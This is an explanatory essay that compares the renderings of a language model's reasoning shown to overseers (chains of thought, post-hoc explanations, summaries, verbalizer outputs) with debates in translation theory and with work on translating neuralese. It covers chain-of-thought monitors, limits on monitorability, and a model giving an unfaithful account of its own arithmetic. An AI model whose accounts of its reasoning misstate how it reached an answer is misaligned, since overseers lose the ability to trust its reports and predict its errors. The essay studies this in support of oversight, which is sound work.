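# Fluent and Faithful Renderings of AI Reasoning for Human Overseers

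## What is being translated when a model's reasoning is shown to people?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, computes with long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Its overseers (the people who judge and correct it, or systems acting for them) depend on renderings, which are texts in ordinary language offered as accounts of the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes the work of oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The success of any of these jobs can depend on whether a rendering matches what the model did.

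A two-digit addition problem shows how the match can fail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic. They asked it to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to describe briefly how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added it to the tens to make 9.

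The method is the column addition taught at school. But the researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated a total near 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Nothing in the traced process corresponds to carrying a 1, or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

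The explanation is partly right. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, and the last-digit path uses the entry for 6 and 9, the same pair the explanation starts from. But the explanation is wrong about where the 9 in 95 came from.

### Tokens, activations and chains of thought

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the lists, partly by bringing in information from other tokens. The model uses the numbers from the last layer to pick one new token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to get the next. The lists produced along the way are called activations. They carry the model's intermediate results, including whatever in Claude 3.5 Haiku amounts to "the sum is near 92".

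Because the request for a one-word answer left no room for written working, the whole sum took place in activations. On harder problems, many models write at length before they answer, and that text is called the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a form of working memory. The reason is that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only upward through the layers while the model works on a token. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

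What counts as "long enough" differs between models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that its GPT-6 Astra model can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought. More of such a model's work resembles the addition case, where the only text about the process came afterwards.

### How the researchers traced the sum

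Activations do not come with labels, so Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable thing, such as a sum ending in 5. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to their paper, reports that this takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly.

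The researchers chose the names of the features, so their account of two paths is also an English description of something that is not English. The best reason to believe it over the model's own account is that they could change a feature and see what happened, whereas no such evidence supports the model's claim that it carried the 1. They found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in an unexpected place, a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to supply the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998, as their account implies it should.

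Claude 3.5 Haiku is not the only model whose arithmetic would look unfamiliar to people if it were described faithfully. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix with a "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module that places numbers on circles and solves several small remainder problems at once. For 6 plus 8, it finds the remainders after dividing the sum by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and together these help determine the answer.

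### Four kinds of rendering

The reply about carrying the 1 is one of four kinds of text that overseers encounter. The kinds differ in their source, in who or what renders it, and in who reads the result.

| Rendering | Source | Who or what renders it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The activations behind each token | The model, before it answers | The model itself, automated monitors, the developer's researchers |
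| Explanation after the answer | In name, the computation that produced the answer | The same model, afterwards | Whoever asked |
| Summary of the chain of thought | The chain of thought, which is already text | Another model, in Anthropic's case | Users and outside software developers |
| Verbalizer's description | Activations at a chosen point in the text | A language model trained for the task | Researchers and auditors |

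A chain of thought is unusual as a rendering because it is part of the process it renders. The model continues from what it has written, so a monitor that reads the chain is reading some of the computation itself. Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor, often another AI system, that reads the chain and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. They value the chain partly because, when the training reward depends only on the final answer, the chain may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. They also call the chain incomplete, since other relevant reasoning may stay in the model's activations. Researchers have tested how much of the computation appears in the chain, with mixed results.

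The source of an explanation given after the answer is harder to identify. The explanation is presented as a rendering of the computation that has just finished, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add and to explain in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations that people wrote in its training data. It learns to add directly, without such text to guide it, and develops its own methods. On this reading, the reply about carrying the 1 is a good rendering of how people describe their own arithmetic rather than of the model's computation.

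A summary of the chain of thought is made from words, so a reader who had both texts could compare them, but most readers have only the summary or nothing. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it, so it cannot correct it. Recent Claude models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users see the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models only in summarised form, "for safety". OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the raw text is available with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for others to run themselves.

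A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn another model's activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version in which one copy of Claude writes a description of an activation and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the original, the better the description scores. Anthropic's researchers have used the results to audit models before release. They have also found confabulations in the verbalizer's output, which are fluent statements with no basis in their source, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model was given. Readers can catch a confabulation about the text by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

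*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) orders what an overseer might see by its distance from the computation: activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for users. Each step away can lose something or add a distortion. A summary, for instance, may drop hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The verbalizer is hard to place in this order because it starts from the activations, but the overseer reads another model's prose about them. That prose can be inaccurate even though its source is close to the computation.

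### Terms for judging a rendering

People praise all of these texts with words like "clear" and "transparent", which run several qualities together.

Fluency is how naturally a text reads in the reader's own language and habits of thought. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow it. The two usually go together, but a bare note reading "near 92, ends in 5, so 95" would be legible while describing addition in a way that hardly anyone would choose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4, based on whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the chain of thought. A chain entirely in another language scores 0, the same as gibberish. Confused reasoning can still score well if the reader can follow it. The paper scores coverage separately, meaning whether the chain contains all the steps a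 person would need to reach the same answer. The reply about carrying the 1 would score well on both, because a reader can get from 36 and 59 to 95 by following it.

Plausibility is how convincing a rendering is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the computation that produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confused the two, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that human judgment of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not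 need the explanation.

The addition case supports them. A reader who checks the reply with pencil and paper will find every step correct, but this checks only the arithmetic, not how the model reached its answer. Showing that the reply was unfaithful required separate evidence from inside the model.

Even then, "unfaithful" is too blunt. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view of verbalizers. For a step to pass Li and colleagues' test, the activations must encode its content and that encoding must help cause the output. By this standard, there is good support for the use of 6 and 9 but none for the carried 1.

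Monitorability is how well a reader of the rendering can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, so it makes sense only once someone has named the property. The reply is good enough for an overseer who wants to know whether 95 is right, because it gives working that anyone can check. But it could mislead an overseer who wants to know where the model is likely to make mistakes. Someone who believed the reply would look for errors in sums that need a carry and would trust the model on 36 plus 52, which needs none. If the model is really combining a rough estimate with a last digit, the estimate could be off in either kind of sum.

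Monitorability also depends on the reader. Li and colleagues gave a jury of AI models the code that another model had examined for security flaws, along with that model's chain of thought, its answer and the reference answer. The jury's grades matched those of human reviewers 42% of the time, while marking everything correct would have matched them 53% of the time. A text can also be easy to follow without being easy to monitor. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's description of the chain of thought of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative" and yet harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

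Translation is a useful comparison because translators also write for readers who cannot check the original, and a smooth version can hide where it departs from its source. Translators have long argued over how far to adapt a text to its readers' habits, and they have conventions for marking what they could not translate. Anthropic raised a similar doubt in 2025, when it asked why English words should be able to convey every nuance of a decision inside a neural network.

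## What have translators argued about fluency and fidelity?

Around 394 the scholar Jerome, best known for his Latin Bible, translated a letter that Bishop Epiphanius had written in Greek to criticise the opinions of another bishop, John of Jerusalem. People all over Palestine wanted copies of the letter. Jerome's friend Eusebius of Cremona could not read Greek, so he asked for a Latin version with the argument made simpler. Jerome dictated one quickly and asked him to keep it private. A year and a half later someone stole the copy from Eusebius's desk. It reached Jerusalem, where Jerome's enemies accused him of falsifying the original, partly because he had written "dear friend" where the Greek had "honourable sir".

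Jerome wrote in *Letter 57*, from 395, that he translated "sense for sense and not word for word". He made an exception for scripture, where he thought even the word order was a mystery. Otherwise he followed Cicero, who had translated Greek speeches by giving readers an equivalent in value rather than a word for each word. He thought that a word-for-word translation sounds uncouth, but that a translator who changes the wording to avoid this seems to be neglecting the job. He judged his own translation by whether it had changed the sense or added any doctrine, and he was sure that it had not.

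Eusebius could not have judged that for himself, because he had no Greek and had to take the Latin on trust, whereas the accusers could compare the two texts. Translating "sense for sense" also leaves the translator to decide what the sense is. Rufinus, whom Jerome suspected of being behind the accusation, later cited Jerome's letter to defend his own translation of a work by the theologian Origen. Jerome considered that translation misleading. The form of address probably mattered little to Eusebius, who wanted to understand the argument, but more to people following a quarrel between bishops.

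### Moving the author or moving the reader

Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian who translated Plato, gave the argument its best-known form in his lecture *On the Different Methods of Translating*. He said that a translator can leave the reader alone and move the author toward the reader, or leave the author alone and move the reader toward the author. He gave the lecture at the Royal Academy of Science in Berlin on 24 June 1813, and many later theories echo it (Pym, 1995, *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*).

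A translator who makes the Roman historian Tacitus write as a German would have written moves the author toward the reader. Scholars now call this domesticating translation. It adapts the source to the reader's idiom so that the result reads like an original. A translator can also move the reader toward the author, by trying to give Germans the impression that Tacitus makes on someone who reads Latin well but never stops noticing that it is foreign. Scholars call this foreignizing translation. It keeps or signals the strangeness of the source, which makes the result somewhat harder to read.

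Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader toward the author when translating scholarship and literature. He set aside business interpreting, where words mostly refer to visible objects and outside facts. In scholarship and literature, he thought, a language shapes its speakers' thoughts as well as expressing them. If so, nobody can know what Tacitus would have written had he been German, because growing up speaking German would have changed his thoughts.

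Schleiermacher considered philosophy one of the hardest cases. The concepts of each language form a connected system, and the parts of one system do not correspond to the parts of another. A translator who wants Plato to sound like a German philosopher has to fit Plato's ideas into German concepts, and he saw nothing that would limit the resulting changes.

He admitted that his own method requires the translator to write a language "bent toward an alien likeness", which will sometimes sound harsh and stiff, and that experts may pity the result. He also said the method requires a flexible language and readers who already want foreign works.

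Schleiermacher thought a good translation needed more than strangeness. Any translation that closely follows the phrases of the original will feel foreign, even a schoolboy's bad one. The translator has to choose which peculiarities to carry over. Schleiermacher wanted to keep an author's consistent use of words. If an author always uses one word for something important, readers lose a connection when the translator varies it for style.

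### The holy kiss and the handshake

*The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012) reprints many of the later contributions, including a 1964 essay by Eugene Nida, a linguist who worked on Bible translation. Nida began from the fact that no two languages match exactly, so a translator has to decide what kind of match to look for.

Formal equivalence matches the message in both form and content. The translator renders nouns as nouns, keeps sentences whole, translates each term with the same word every time, and leaves idioms more or less literal. Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers substantially the same relationship to the message as the original readers had. The wording should be natural enough for a bilingual person to recognise it as what people would really say.

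In Romans 16:16, Paul tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and probably adds a note explaining that this was a customary greeting in New Testament times. J. B. Phillips, whose English New Testament Nida offers as a leading example of dynamic equivalence, drops the word "holy" and has them give one another "a hearty handshake all around". An English reader of Phillips immediately understands that Paul wants a warm greeting and no awkwardness, but also comes away with a false belief about what early Christians did.

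Nida had good reasons for accepting losses like these. Speakers of Shilluk, a language of Sudan, talk about repentance with an idiom about spitting on the ground in front of someone or something. They might understand a phrase about changing one's mind about sin, but Nida wanted readers to find a text meaningful as well. For readers who have never seen snow, "white as egret feathers" may work better than "white as snow".

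Nida also recognized limits to adaptation. In many parts of West Africa, people clear the path for a chief, and throwing branches in his way is a grave insult. To readers there, the disciples who spread branches before Jesus on the road to Jerusalem seem to be insulting him. A translator can't fix this by rewording the passage without changing the story, so Nida would explain it in a footnote. He thought formal translations were valid for some readers, such as linguists, or students of Plato who need to see where a key term recurs.

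Dynamic equivalence depends partly on how the original readers responded, which a translator cannot observe. Nobody can ask Paul's first readers, for example. Venuti makes a related criticism of Nida's earlier proposal to translate "desert" as "abandoned place" for Maya readers. Nida reasoned that they could not imagine land without vegetation unless someone had cleared it for maize, and he treated both terms as referring to the same thing. Venuti replies that the translator has constructed that shared thing, largely out of what the receiving culture finds comprehensible.

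### Nabokov against readability

The novelist Vladimir Nabokov rejected translations that try to reproduce the original's effect. In a 1955 essay, about five years into translating and annotating Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, he complained about reviewers who write that a translation "reads smoothly" when they cannot read the original. Such a reviewer may be praising platitudes that the translator substituted for something intricate. Nabokov thought the clumsiest literal translation "a thousand times more useful than the prettiest paraphrase". Jacovi and Goldberg warn about AI explanations for the same reason.

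Nabokov's examples are more persuasive than his insults. He translates two of Pushkin's lines about the pleasures of Onegin's summer in the country as "sometimes a white-skinned dark-eyed girl's / young and fresh kiss". In Babette Deutsch's 1936 verse translation, the kiss comes only "if a black-eyed girl permitted". Her line keeps the metre and reads easily, but Pushkin does not mention permission. Adding it is a serious change if, as Nabokov thinks, the lines refer to Onegin's sexual relations with his serfs.

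Deutsch's translation also omits the girl's white skin. Pushkin included it because he was translating, without saying so, a line by the French poet André Chénier about "une blanche aux yeux noirs". Nabokov reports that none of Pushkin's English, French or German translators had noticed the borrowing. A reader of Deutsch's English would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

When Nabokov translated literally, he tried to convey what each word meant, not just substitute the first equivalent in the dictionary. The Russian word *belyanka* could become "a white one", but he called that false literalism because the word means a white-skinned girl. In another passage, where Pushkin envies the waves that lie down at a woman's feet, Nabokov counted eleven key words in English and thought that adding even one more would betray the text. A translator who wanted "shore" to rhyme with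 "before" would have to add several. So he gave up the rhyme and used commentary to supply what the English alone could not.

The poet and translator Dudley Fitts criticised Nabokov for this in 1958 and argued that a translated poem has to be another poem. Fitts had a point, because someone who wants to know why Russians love Pushkin will not find out from an accurate account of what the words mean. Venuti observes that Nabokov despised translations that suit the public but was writing for a public of his own, academic readers who wanted the commentary.

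### The invisible translator

Venuti (1991) argued more broadly in *Genealogies of Translation Theory* that publishers, reviewers and readers call a translation successful when it reads so fluently that it does not seem to be a translation. Translators achieve this with straightforward syntax, current usage, consistent language and unambiguous words. The translation then seems transparent, as if the reader were reading what the author wrote. Venuti considers this transparency an illusion, because the translator has rewritten the whole text and fluency hides that work. He traced the history of this preference for fluency in English-language translation in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995).

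Some translators have wanted the fluency that Venuti criticizes. Nida cites J. H. Frere, who in 1820 thought the language of a translation should be "a pure, impalpable and invisible element", and Edgar Goodspeed, who thought the best translation makes its readers forget that they are reading one.

Venuti thinks that translators' invisibility leads to low status and poor terms of work for them, and that it also harms readers. Munday (2016), in *Foreignization and domestication in translation*, quotes his description of domestication as "an ethnocentric reduction of the foreign text to receiving cultural values". English-speaking readers believe they are encountering a foreign author, when the translation has made that author fit their expectations. Publishers add to the effect by choosing foreign books that already suit domestic taste.

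A translation also contains things that the source did not. Venuti points out in *How to Read Translation* that a translation first loses the sound and order of the original words, along with everything they suggest to a native reader. The replacement words carry different associations, so translators have to control what they add as well as limit what they lose, and readers who think only about loss will overlook the additions.

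Foreignizing translation has the same problem, as one of Venuti's own examples shows. His 1991 article discusses Schleiermacher's phrase about a language that bends toward a foreign one. The translator André Lefevere rendered it as "bent toward a foreign likeness", which is ordinary English. Venuti suggested "toward a foreign likeness bent", which follows the German word order.

That order is normal in German but sounds archaic in English, as Venuti acknowledges. His version makes readers notice that they are reading a translation, but it does so through an antique tone that the German did not have. He accepts that no translation escapes the values of the language it is written in. Translators construct a foreignizing style, so readers who take awkward English as proof of authenticity make the same mistake as those who take smooth English for the author's own voice.

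### Berman's deforming tendencies

If fluency hides what a translator has changed, finding the changes requires comparing the translation with the original. The French translator Antoine Berman, who worked mainly on Latin American literature, drew on such comparisons in a 1985 essay that lists twelve "deforming tendencies" in translations of novels and essays. He thought these tendencies were largely unconscious, and that translators could not free themselves from them merely by becoming aware of them.

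Rationalization restructures and reorders sentences to suit an idea of how prose ought to proceed. It usually begins with the punctuation. It also makes prose more abstract, for instance by turning verbs into nouns. Marc Chapiro, who translated *The Brothers Karamazov* into French, said it was impossible to reproduce the "bushy undergrowth" of Dostoevsky's sentences. Berman considered this undergrowth part of the prose. A translator who removes it makes a disorderly text orderly while seeming to leave its meaning unchanged.

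Clarification makes definite what the original leaves indefinite. The Argentine novelist Roberto Arlt wrote a phrase that means roughly "the excesses were displaced by the excessiveness of hope". According to Berman, French usage requires the translator to specify what the excesses were excesses of, which settles something that Arlt left open. Berman thought one of translation's great powers was to reveal something hidden in the original, but he objected to spelling out what is not meant to be clear there, for instance by reducing several possible meanings to one.

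Expansion makes a translation longer without adding meaning. It results partly from rationalization and clarification, because untangling and explaining take more words. Berman's example is Armel Guerne's French translation of *Moby-Dick*, which he found bloated. Guerne also lengthened the fragments of the German poet Novalis, even though they were meant to be brief.

The destruction of underlying networks is harder to see. Certain words in a literary work echo one another, sometimes across chapters, and form a pattern beneath the surface of the story that the translation breaks. In Arlt's novel *Los siete locos*, the words for gate, cage, giant and alley are *portalón*, *jaulón*, *gigantón* and *callejón*. They share the ending *-ón*, which in Spanish can make a thing bigger, and Berman thought that these words gave the book the exaggerated scale of a dream. The English words lose the shared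 ending, but a translator could defend each of them, and someone who checked the translation one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong.

The other eight tendencies cover style, vocabulary and the mixture of voices in a text.

| Tendency | What the translator does |
|---|---|
| Ennoblement, or its opposite, popularization | Makes plain prose elegant, or turns popular speech into fake slang |
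| Qualitative impoverishment | Replaces words that are rich in sound or imagery with flatter ones |
| Quantitative impoverishment | Uses fewer different words, such as one word for "face" where Arlt has three |
| Destruction of rhythms | Breaks up the movement of the prose, as when a French translator turned four punctuation marks in Faulkner into twenty-two |
| Destruction of linguistic patternings | Brings in kinds of sentence that the author systematically avoids |
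| Destruction of vernacular networks, or their exoticization | Removes local speech, or exaggerates it and sets it in italics |
| Destruction of expressions and idioms | Replaces foreign idioms with domestic ones |
| Effacement of the superimposition of languages | Merges several dialects or languages into one |

Berman called the list provisional and said it came from his own experience. But anyone with both the original and the translation can check parts of it. For example, expansion and quantitative impoverishment together imply that a translation will tend to be longer than its original but use a smaller range of words.

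*Berman's Negative Deformation Tendencies in the Persian…* reports how often each tendency appears in a Persian translation of a novel. Rationalization was the most frequent. Two others, quantitative impoverishment and the destruction of linguistic patternings, did not occur at all. One novel is limited evidence, and the counts depend on someone's judgment of what qualifies as an instance. Still, the result suggests that the twelve tendencies are more like common habits, some much stronger than others, than laws that every translation obeys.

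### One idiom, translated twice

In Conrad's *Typhoon*, a man "did not care a tinker's curse". André Gide translated this literally into French, although French has equivalent idioms, such as "Il s'en fichait comme de l'an quarante". Berman objected to substituting such idioms, because a translator who does so throughout a novel ends up with English-speaking sailors who think in French images.

Translating that French idiom into English presents the same choice from the other side. A domesticating version would be:

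"He couldn't have cared less about it."

A foreignizing version would be:

"He cared about it as he did about the year forty."

The first translation keeps the man's indifference and the casual tone. It loses the year forty and any sign that the French used an image, so an English reader would never think to ask about it.

The second keeps the image but loses the point, because an English reader cannot tell whether people care about the year forty a great deal or not at all. The phrase also sounds inventive in English, whereas in French it is a stock expression, so the man seems more eccentric than he is. A note could explain the meaning, but it could not make the phrase feel ordinary.

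The first version is better for a reader who only needs to know whether the man will help, but a reader studying how French speakers express indifference needs the second.

### Purpose and loyalty

The German scholar Hans Vermeer built skopos theory, named after the Greek word for an aim, around that kind of difference. In a 1989 essay, he argued that translating is an action, that every action has an aim, and that the aim should decide how to translate. Instructions for a device succeed if they explain smoothly how to assemble and handle it, but a scholarly edition has a different aim. It follows that a source text has no single correct translation.

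Vermeer said that many people had misread this as permission to adapt everything to the reader. He considered imitating the original as closely as possible a legitimate aim, since a translator might copy a text's syntax to show it to readers. Translators who say they simply translate what is there also have an aim, even if they haven't thought about it. He wanted clients to state the purpose of a translation in detail, and translators to speak up when a client had misjudged how readers would receive it. Seen this way, Jerome's simplified letter was reasonable for Eusebius, and the people who wanted to use it as evidence needed a different translation.

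But a client's purpose might be to mislead, and the bare principle gives no grounds for objecting to a translator who serves that purpose skilfully. Christiane Nord, who worked in the same tradition, therefore added a requirement of loyalty in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (1997). She distinguished fidelity, a relation between two texts, from loyalty, a responsibility that the translator has to people, including the author, the readers and the client. Nord's translator can change a good deal, but should not work against the author's intentions or deceive readers who expect a different kind of translation.

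A fluent translation can be loyal if the translator tells readers, through notes or other marks, what sort of translation it is. Loyalty seems a better standard than fidelity alone for readers like Eusebius, who cannot compare the translation with the original but can find out what kind of translation they have.

Other critics doubt that the choice between domesticating and foreignizing describes what translators do. Schleiermacher had warned that mixing his two methods would leave author and reader unable to meet. Maria Tymoczko, who studied English translations of early Irish literature, replied in effect that translators mix them constantly. A translation can stay close to its source in some respects and depart radically from it in others, so a single scale can't measure how close it is. Nabokov's *Onegin* keeps Pushkin's meanings but gives up his rhymes, while Deutsch's keeps rhyme but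 changes the meanings, so which is closer to Pushkin depends on the feature being compared. Tymoczko also complained that Venuti never gave firm criteria for which translations count as foreignizing.

Venuti had linked the preference for fluent translations to the dominance of British and American culture. In a 1996 review called *Venuti's Visibility*, Anthony Pym pointed out that publishers and readers in France, Spain and Brazil also expect fluent translations, so the power of English cannot be the whole reason. This weakens Venuti's political argument more than his account of how fluency works. If anything, it suggests that the preference for fluent texts is more general than he thought.

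Venuti's position is milder than the two labels suggest. He wants translations to be readable, but he complains that publishers and reviewers accept only a narrow standard English as readable. He would like translators to use dialect, slang and older forms where the source text justifies it.

### What can be tested outside literature

Much of this argument concerns literary value or cultural politics, and an overseer reading a model's chain of thought can ignore that part. But some of the claims apply whenever one person rewrites a text for another who cannot read the source.

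Venuti claims that fluency conceals a translator's intervention. If he is right, people who see only a fluent text should find it hard to tell where someone has altered it. An experimenter could test this by making the same alterations in a fluent version and a rough one, then asking readers to find them. If readers found them equally well in both, that would be evidence against his claim. The experiment would not measure how much fluency also increases readers' trust.

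Testing Berman's claim that smoothing follows regular patterns requires both the source and its rendering. A researcher who has a chain of thought and its summary can look for reasoning steps that have been put in a tidier order, doubts that have become conclusions, and a recurring term that has been replaced by several synonyms. Expansion, another of Berman's patterns, is less likely in a summary because summaries have to be short, so his list needs adjusting for each kind of rendering. A description of activations is harder to check this way because activations are not text.

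If Vermeer is right that the best rendering depends on its use, the ranking of two renderings should reverse when the reader's task changes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 gives some reason to expect this, since it helps a reader check the answer but could mislead a reader who wants to predict the model's mistakes.

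## What would a rendering of a model's reasoning have to preserve to be faithful?

An overseer can't check an English account of a model's activations against the original, as Jerome's accusers could check his Latin against the Greek, because nobody reads activations as a language. There is also no set of activations paired with correct English versions, like the parallel texts that translation software learns from. So before anyone can judge a rendering, they have to decide what it should have in common with its source.

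Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, worked on a small version of this problem. They trained pairs of neural networks, called agents, to play cooperative games in which each agent sees something the other does not. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their destinations without colliding. The agents exchange messages, each a list of 64 numbers. Training adjusted these numbers, along with everything else, to raise the score, and nobody decided what they should mean. The researchers called the resulting code "neuralese".

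The agents could use several different codes to keep the cars apart. They might report their exact coordinates at every step, or only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. If the messages were in English, anyone could tell which of these the agents were doing.

Translating an agent's message into the phrase people use most often in the same situations can mistranslate it, because two speakers in the same situation may say different things. In slides about the work, Andreas and colleagues give the example of a difficult formula, to which one speaker responds "not sure" and another "yes". A dictionary built from such pairs would list "yes" as a translation of "not sure".

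### The same belief or the same action

One approach uses an idea from the philosophy of language, that the meaning of an utterance lies in the conditions under which it is true. It puts this in terms of probability, so that a message means whatever a listener who knows the speaker's habits would come to believe on receiving it. This definition works for a list of numbers as well as for a sentence.

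Let *s* be the speaker's state, which here means what the speaker observes. Let *c* be what the listener observes, and *z* the message. The listener's belief, β(*z*, *c*), gives each possible state the probability

p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(c | s) / Σ p(z | s′) p(c | s′)

where the sum runs over every state *s′* that the speaker might be in. This is Bayes' rule for a listener who starts out thinking all states equally likely. The term p(z | s) is how often a speaker in state *s* sends *z*, so a message counts in favour of the states in which speakers tend to send it. The researchers could get this number for agents from the agents' own networks. For people, they estimated it from records of the words that people use for the same things.

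To score a proposed translation *z′*, they compared the two beliefs:

q(z, z′) = the average, over situations in which the two messages come up, of KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one belief, expressed as a set of probabilities, is from another. For each state, it takes the logarithm of the first belief's probability divided by the second's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first belief's probabilities. It is zero when the beliefs are identical, and infinite when the second gives zero probability to a state that has a positive probability in the first. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

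Another possible criterion is to choose the phrase that makes the listener do the right thing. Andreas and colleagues show with an example that the two criteria can conflict. One language has a separate name for each of three shapes, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The shapes are a hexagon and two others, which we can call a triangle and an octagon. The triangle and the hexagon are large, and the octagon is small. The speaker sees one of the shapes, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. The table gives the belief that each word produces.

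| Word | Triangle (large) | Hexagon (large) | Octagon (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "many" | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the speaker says "hexagon", and a translator has to choose between "many" and "few". The divergence from "hexagon" to "many" is log(1 ÷ ½), or about 0.69, while the divergence to "few" is infinite because the hexagon has zero probability under "few". A translator who wants to preserve beliefs therefore chooses "many".

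But a listener who hears "many" thinks the shape is equally likely to be large or small, and will pull the correct lever only half the time. A listener who hears "few" thinks of the triangle and correctly pulls "large". A translator who cares only about the lever therefore chooses "few". The listener then pulls the correct lever every time, but is certain that the shape is the triangle when it isn't.

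This hardly matters if the listener uses the belief only for the lever task, but it does matter if the listener also uses it to, say, guess what the speaker will do in a game where the number of sides counts. Overseers are usually in the second position, since they read a rendering partly to predict what a model will do in cases they haven't seen. Andreas and colleagues chose the belief criterion because they wanted users to form true beliefs about how a system works.

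### What preserving beliefs guarantees

For a simplified game with one message and one action, the researchers bounded how much reward is lost by choosing beliefs over actions. They assumed that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that listeners choose the action that looks best given what they believe. Proposition 1 in their paper states that if *q* is at most *D*, a listener who relies on the translation earns on average at most √(2*D*) less than one who knows the speaker's language.

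The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between the two beliefs, in total probability, to √(*D*/2) when their divergence is *D*. This difference changes the expected reward of any action by at most √(*D*/2). The listener can overrate the action they choose by this much and underrate the one they should have chosen by the same amount, so they lose at most 2√(*D*/2) = √(2*D*).

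*D* is roughly 0.02 when the original message would leave a listener undecided between two possibilities and the translation makes them 60% confident in one. The loss is then at most √0.04, or 0.2, which is a loose bound for such a small error. Once *D* reaches 0.5, the bound no longer limits the loss. For "hexagon" and "many", it is about 1.18, more than the whole reward. Nearly correct beliefs limit the damage to actions, but good actions don't guarantee correct beliefs, since "few" leads to perfect actions and a completely wrong belief.

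Andreas and colleagues then tried the method on three games. A statistical model standing in for a human listener received a translated message and chose which of two situations the speaker was in, so random guessing would be right half the time. The model agreed with real people's judgments in 77% to 83% of cases.

| Game | People's own words | Agents' messages, translated by shared situations | Agents' messages, translated by matching beliefs |
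|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colours | 83% | 72% | 86% |
| Describing birds | 77% | 57% | 75% |
| Driving | 77% | 45% | 57% |

Matching beliefs worked better in every game. In the colour game, the translated messages did slightly better than people's own words, which the researchers attribute to the agents having found a more effective strategy. In the driving game, the result was only slightly better than guessing.

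They also showed that the method can find a rare phrase. If people use several distinct strategies and one of them matches the agent's exactly, the lowest *q* picks out phrases from that strategy, however rarely people use it. Counting shared situations would favour the most common phrase instead. This result matters for models whose methods are unusual but describable, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding, but it does not help if no phrase matches.

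### How close is this to formal and dynamic equivalence?

The action criterion resembles Nida's dynamic equivalence. Translating "hexagon" as "few" is like translating "holy kiss" as "handshake", because both produce the right response but leave a false belief. Nida wanted readers to understand the message and be moved by it, as well as to behave in the right way. Researchers have an advantage over Nida because they can run an agent's original listener as often as they like.

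The belief criterion is harder to match with formal equivalence. Both put an accurate understanding of the source ahead of a convenient response, but a formal translation also follows the form of the source. The belief criterion ignores form, so two phrases that produce the same belief get the same score even if their structures differ. In this respect, both of Andreas and colleagues' criteria are on Nida's dynamic side, because they measure an effect on a listener.

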